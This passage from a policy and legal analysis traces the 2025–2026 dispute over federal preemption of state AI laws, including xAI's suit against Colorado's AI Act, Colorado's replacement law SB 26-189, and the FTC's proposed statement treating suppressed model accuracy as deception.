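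When Hewitt introduced the order as preempting the states, Sacks corrected him. "This E.O. is not the preemption itself," he said, but a roadmap to it, and "we will ultimately need a law from Congress". The order's critics agreed on that point. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argued that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state laws by order and that Congress had not delegated any. In E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*, Pat Parenteau, an emeritus law professor in Vermont, called the order "long on rhetoric and short on legal authority" and said courts would have to decide any conflict with a federal statute case by case.

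The pressure the administration could apply in the meantime remained in dispute. The Brennan Center saw the order as an attempt to intimidate states into dropping their laws. Sacks replied that the Justice Department could already sue states and that the order only coordinated existing tools under one policy. His reply is sound for the lawsuits but less convincing for the grants, because agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress has allowed.

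### Republican objections

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was the best-known Republican opponent. On December 8 he wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress theoretically could (Michigan Public, 2025). A week later he said Florida had a right to regulate AI despite the order. He was preparing a state bill covering parental controls, privacy, unauthorized use of people's likenesses, and harms from data centers, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wanted a different order that would protect children and leave state laws alone. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president.

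These men wanted to keep their own powers, not to defend Colorado's law. A warning about woke AI in Denver did not explain why Florida should lose its rules on chatbots and children. Sacks answered that Republican states could not protect themselves alone. He told Hewitt that almost all the major AI companies were in California, so its laws would become the effective standard everywhere, and that Trump was the only elected official who could prevent it. Sacks had briefed governors and their staffs by phone the week before and offered to meet them in Washington.

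He also assured Hewitt that the administration would not challenge the states in some areas, including child safety, and that the order listed those areas. But the order's exceptions limit only what Sacks could propose to Congress, not the task force, the Commerce list or the funding conditions. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, accused him of apparently misleading Republican governors on this point. He may have been describing how the administration meant to use its discretion, but a governor could not have enforced that promise.

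According to MRC Free Speech America, some conservatives also worried that a future Democratic administration could turn a single federal standard against them. This is Sacks's argument about California applied to Washington, where one election could change the rules for all fifty states. Trump had touched on the risk in November when he told investors that they would need one approval and added, "Hopefully, you have the right President."

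### The March 2026 framework

The White House released its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026, in a document of about three pages. Lawyers discussed it on Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House AI Framework* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Ballard Spahr. One of the firm's partners, Gregory Szewczyk, listed three kinds of state law that the White House wanted Congress to preempt:

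- laws that regulate the development of AI;
- laws that penalize developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models;
- laws that unduly burden the use of AI for things people may lawfully do without it.

Szewczyk thought the first was directed mainly at safety laws such as SB 53, and the other two at parts of the Colorado act. The protection for developers matches Sacks's complaint that Colorado held an AI developer responsible for a lender's decision. The protection would apply without anyone having to prove that the act made models woke or untruthful.

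State discrimination law would survive under the framework, which left states their traditional power to enforce generally applicable laws, including consumer protection laws, against AI companies and users. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who was sympathetic to the proposal, said its purpose was to keep states out of "the algorithmic design business" while preserving their authority over matters such as housing discrimination. On that reading, a state could still punish a lender for discriminating with software, but could not impose Colorado's duty of care on the software's designer. Illinois's employment law is harder to classify because it forbids familiar kinds of discrimination but names AI explicitly. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) found no court decisions that settle what "generally applicable" would mean here and predicted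 that an answer would take years.

The same division would affect models' output. Trump had written in December that a national framework should ensure "censorship is prevented". If Congress barred states from regulating how developers design their models, a Democratic state could not dictate a chatbot's answers about race or sex, and a Republican state could not require political neutrality. Conservatives would have to rely on federal law or the companies for that neutrality.

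The framework may also have offered less on child safety than the December order had suggested. It would spare "generally applicable" child safety laws, but Bullock noted on the podcast that the failed moratorium had already exempted generally applicable laws of every kind. He inferred from the wording that the White House still meant to override child safety rules written specifically for AI, which Blackburn and her allies wanted to keep. Stout read the exception more generously. Bullock thought Congress was very unlikely to pass the plan, while Stout thought parts of it might be added to other bills. The Colorado AI Act was still due to take effect on June 30, and without a new federal law, only a court or Colorado's legislators could stop it.

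## The courts, Colorado's repeal and the Federal Trade Commission in 2026

On April 9, 2026, twenty days after the White House released its framework, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court in Denver to block the Colorado AI Act. xAI makes the Grok language models and has no offices in Colorado. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the act would force the company to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote Colorado's views, particularly on racial justice. The company brought six constitutional claims against Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce the act: two on free speech, two on interstate commerce, one on vagueness and one on equal protection.

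Weiser had not filed an answer by mid-November, because the court had suspended the deadlines. His office declined to comment to Reuters in April. The most likely defenses come from the text of the act.

### Free speech

xAI began from the premise that a developer expresses itself when it selects training data, tunes a model and writes its system prompt. It compared these choices to designing a video game or curating a social media feed, which the Supreme Court has treated as protected speech. It then argued that reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination would mean retraining or constraining Grok, so Colorado would be compelling it to change its message. A law that compels speech in this way usually has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning that the state must show it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. xAI said that existing discrimination laws already offered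 a less restrictive way.

Sacks had said that developers would have to withhold, sanitize or distort true answers. xAI likewise predicted "sanitized versions of Grok's outputs" and, unlike Sacks, described how a developer might produce them. The developer could add sentences to the training data so that "she worked as an engineer" appears as well as "he worked as an engineer", rewrite the system prompt, or suppress the parts of a model that contribute most to biased results. None of these necessarily makes an answer less true. xAI also said that every way of meeting the duty involved changing the model, but a developer can more simply warn customers about a weakness or refuse to sell the model for a use it hasn't tested.

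xAI already restricted uses in part of its business. Its consumer terms forbid people to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters. Since the act's duty of care covered only "intended and contracted uses", it probably would not have reached the consumer chatbot, where the free-speech argument is strongest. The terms for business customers contain no such ban, and xAI said those customers used Grok to help make decisions in health care and legal services. The duty could have applied there, where that argument is weaker.

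The other speech claim concerned the act's disclosures. Courts give states more room to require purely factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial advertising. xAI argued that this exception did not apply because its documents would not be advertisements and researchers disagree about how to measure bias. It cited *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision by a federal court in Colorado, to argue that strict scrutiny applies when a state makes companies describe their products' risks. However, PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that a federal court had refused in March to suspend a California law on disclosing training data, which xAI was also challenging. The disclosure claim does not depend on Sacks's argument, since a company can object to writing a report whether or not the law would make its model woke.

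### Interstate commerce and vagueness

The act protected Colorado residents without specifying where they had to be when a company made a decision about them. xAI gave the example of a Coloradan who visits an out-of-state medical office that uses Grok. In the 2023 pork case, the Supreme Court left open a challenge to state laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. But xAI has customers in Colorado, and a judge might have read the act as covering only decisions with a real link to Colorado.

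xAI also argued that the burden on national commerce clearly exceeded any local benefit, since legislators had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating against anyone. It said it would have to alter its products nationwide, which does not fit Sacks's prediction of a separate model for Colorado.

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. xAI asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian people in the nineteenth century. It also suggested that a judge who used AI to list clerkship applicants' schools and grades in a spreadsheet might be using a high-risk system. These are fair points, but some of xAI's other objections are weaker. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and the attorney general could have clarified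 several of the other terms by regulation.

### Equal protection and the Justice Department

xAI aimed its last claim at the exemption for expanding a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, as the Supreme Court did in 2023 when it struck down Harvard's race-conscious admissions. xAI said Colorado had given it an impermissible choice. It could keep a truth-seeking model and risk liability for any disparate impact, or build a model to increase diversity and be safe.

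The choice was less stark than that, because the exemption covered only systems used solely to expand a pool, which hardly describes a general-purpose model such as Grok, and only unlawful impacts counted as algorithmic discrimination. But "expanding" could arguably mean either advertising a job to more people or lowering the passing score for some of them, and Colorado would have had trouble defending the second. Even if xAI had won on this point, the court might have struck out only the exemption and left the duty of care in place.

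The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He noted in an order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies its public importance. Sacks had told Hugh Hewitt in December that free speech and interstate commerce were the best grounds for a lawsuit. The department relied on equal protection instead, but its language resembled his. Civil Rights Division head Harmeet Dhillon said states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

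The department objected to the duty to prevent discrimination as well as to the exemption. It said companies using AI would have to monitor results and correct them "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". It argued that because some disparities are inevitable, companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems to remove them, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

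This is a better argument than Sacks's because it addresses the word "unlawful". A law that covers only unlawful effects is less reassuring to a company if the company must guess in advance what a court would find unlawful. But lenders and employers already have to make that guess under older disparate-impact law, and they can respond by changing a neutral criterion, as the lender in the earlier example did. The department could only assume that companies would calibrate by group instead.

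### A stay without a ruling

The parties also asked the court on April 24 to suspend the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung did so three days later. He wrote that a stay would spare everyone the cost of litigating and would not harm xAI, which did not oppose it. He did not consider whether the act was constitutional. According to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the practical reason for waiting was that the act would likely be replaced.

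Chung's order covers both the old act and any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules for the act or its replacement. The attorney general may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI.

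### The replacement law

The Colorado House passed SB 26-189 on May 9 by 57 votes to 6. It had passed the original act by 41 to 22. Polis signed the new bill on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Automated technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
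| Discrimination | Separate duty of reasonable care | Existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's risk program and impact assessments | Required, with some exemptions | Not required |
| Developer's documents | Uses, data and limitations, plus discrimination risks and data governance | Uses, data categories, limitations, instructions and updates |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Reasons, correction and appeal | Access to data, correction and human review |
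| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Deployers must still tell people before using the technology for a consequential decision. The new law covers more kinds of software and can include older scoring programs that people wouldn't usually call AI. But it covers fewer decisions, because legislators dropped legal services and exempted uses such as routine tasks, advertising and fraud prevention.

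A mortgage lender will no longer have to assess its model for discrimination every year. It will have to notify applicants and tell those it rejects how to correct wrong data and request a human review. If the model leads to unlawful discrimination, the lender and the developer can both be liable under existing Colorado law, in proportion to their responsibility. The developer is not liable if the lender used the model in a way the developer did not intend. This exemption addresses much of Sacks's complaint that developers could not foresee every use of their tools, although a developer that sells a model for lending can still be liable for its part in a discriminatory loan decision.

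### Why legislators replaced the act

Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the act long before Sacks criticized it. In June 2024, a month after signing it, Polis issued a joint statement with Weiser and Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, promising to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several other officials, including Senator Michael Bennet and Denver's mayor, asked legislators to delay it until January 2027, the month its replacement will take effect. That August, Weiser called the act "really problematic", and Rodriguez proposed in the special session to drop its duty of care.

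The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association had also warned in 2024, before Sacks criticized the act, that it would hold back innovation. Industry criticism helped stall the alternatives in the special session. Other states were also retreating from AI regulation before Sacks spoke. Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill as burdensome in March 2025, and Texas narrowed its law to require intent for discrimination claims.

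The xAI lawsuit came too late to explain the main change, the removal of the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. Polis had convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts in October 2025, and its draft of March 17, 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued, had already removed that duty. Arnold & Porter described the draft as the basis for SB 26-189. When xAI filed its complaint, though, no legislator had introduced the proposal, and the session was due to end in about a month. The suit may have added urgency, but so would the approaching start date of June 30, which legislators had set themselves.

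Trump's December order is harder to rule out as an influence, because the working group negotiated while Colorado faced a threat to its federal funding. Arnold & Porter called this pressure a "backdrop" to the talks, which fits the evidence. Weiser said publicly that he would challenge the order if the administration withheld money over the act. Sacks may have had some indirect influence through the order, but there is no direct evidence that his argument about woke AI changed any Colorado legislator's mind. Legislators also kept developers' liability for discrimination, one of the things he had objected to.

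### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

Trump had told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain by March how the federal ban on deception affects state AI laws. The deadline passed, and some observers assumed the Commission had dropped the idea, according to Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). But on July 1, almost four months late and seven weeks after Colorado's repeal, the Commission voted 2–0 to propose a statement.

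According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the Commission based its argument for the proposal on companies' own descriptions of their products, such as Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion". Customers who read such claims expect a model to try for the most accurate answer. If its developer secretly prioritizes something else, customers may rely on answers they would otherwise have questioned, and the developer may have deceived them under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Commission's example was a company that trains a model to override facts to correct "historical injustices". An ordinary mistake, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, would not count as deception.

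Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* called this a significant extension of traditional deception law, from what companies say about AI products to how they design and optimize models. The Commission reasoned that a developer that alters its model to avoid liability in Colorado can still deceive its customers, and that a state cannot excuse a violation of federal law. The FTC (2026) therefore regards a law such as Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal law.

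The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" its act but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns", referring to its section on liability. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explained that, in the Commission's view, both versions expose AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes caused by their customers. That is partly true, but the new section applies existing discrimination law and protects developers from liability for unintended uses. If the pressure created by this liability is enough for preemption, the Commission's reasoning would threaten many ordinary state civil rights laws whenever a company uses AI. The White House's March framework, by contrast, would have let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws.

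The theory works best for a secret adjustment that makes a model less accurate, such as the lower passing score in the earlier mortgage example. Colorado's new law does not require such an adjustment.

The Commission also weakened its own case for preemption. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company could avoid deception by making "truthful, non-misleading representations" about its model's aims, though a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough. A developer that can satisfy Colorado's law and tell its customers how it did so can therefore obey both state and federal law, which would give Colorado a strong answer to any claim that compliance with both is impossible.

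### Replies to the Commission

Some critics, including Bilal Sayyed, agreed that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom (Sayyed, 2026), he cited earlier cases over false claims about AI performance, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. Such cases are simpler than the ones the Commission now had in mind, because the company had made a specific claim that investigators could test.

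The law firm ZwillGen argued in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the Commission had misunderstood both the word "accurate" and the way developers build AI systems. A developer has to choose training data and tune a model before anyone can use it, so there is no untouched version whose answers a state could distort. Sacks's image of a DEI layer on top of a truthful model has the same weakness. Accuracy is easier to define for a credit model, whose predictions a lender can compare with actual defaults, than for a chatbot's answer about racism.

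In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the EFF (2026) said the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the Commission "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". They feared that officials could use the policy's vague terms for "jawboning", or informal pressure on developers. They also argued that the Commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Commission to withdraw the whole proposal, calling it "unprecedented and legally unsupported".

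The free-speech objection is awkward for the administration's allies. xAI had told the court in Denver that every choice it makes in developing Grok is protected expression. If so, a developer's choice to give diversity more weight is protected too, and federal officials have no more right than Colorado to overrule it. The Commission's best reply is that it would punish only misleading marketing, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is sound if a company has promised something specific about accuracy, but weaker if the Commission infers the promise from a general slogan and then decides for itself which answers break it.

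The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Even if the FTC finalized it, the courts would still have to decide whether federal law displaces Colorado's.

### The approach to January 2027

Congress could settle that question by passing a preemption law, but it had not enacted any of the proposed national frameworks when xAI sued in April. In late July, Arnold & Porter was still advising companies to prepare for Colorado's law and to keep records, in case the Commission asked, showing that they had changed their models' outputs for legitimate, disclosed reasons.

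The attorney general is expected to write rules before January 1 on details such as what it means for software to "materially influence" a decision. Those rules will also restart the lawsuit, and xAI will have 28 days to act once they are final. The docket showed no request for an injunction by November 16, and its only entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal, so the attorney general had probably not adopted the rules by mid-October. xAI may also need to amend its complaint, which centers on the repealed act's duty of care and diversity exemption.

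Unless the court rules before the new year, SB 26-189 will take effect while Chung's order still prevents the attorney general from enforcing it. Companies will have to give people notices, corrections and human reviews from the first day, but the state will not be able to penalize violations until at least 14 days after a ruling. Even then, it will not be able to pursue the earlier violations.
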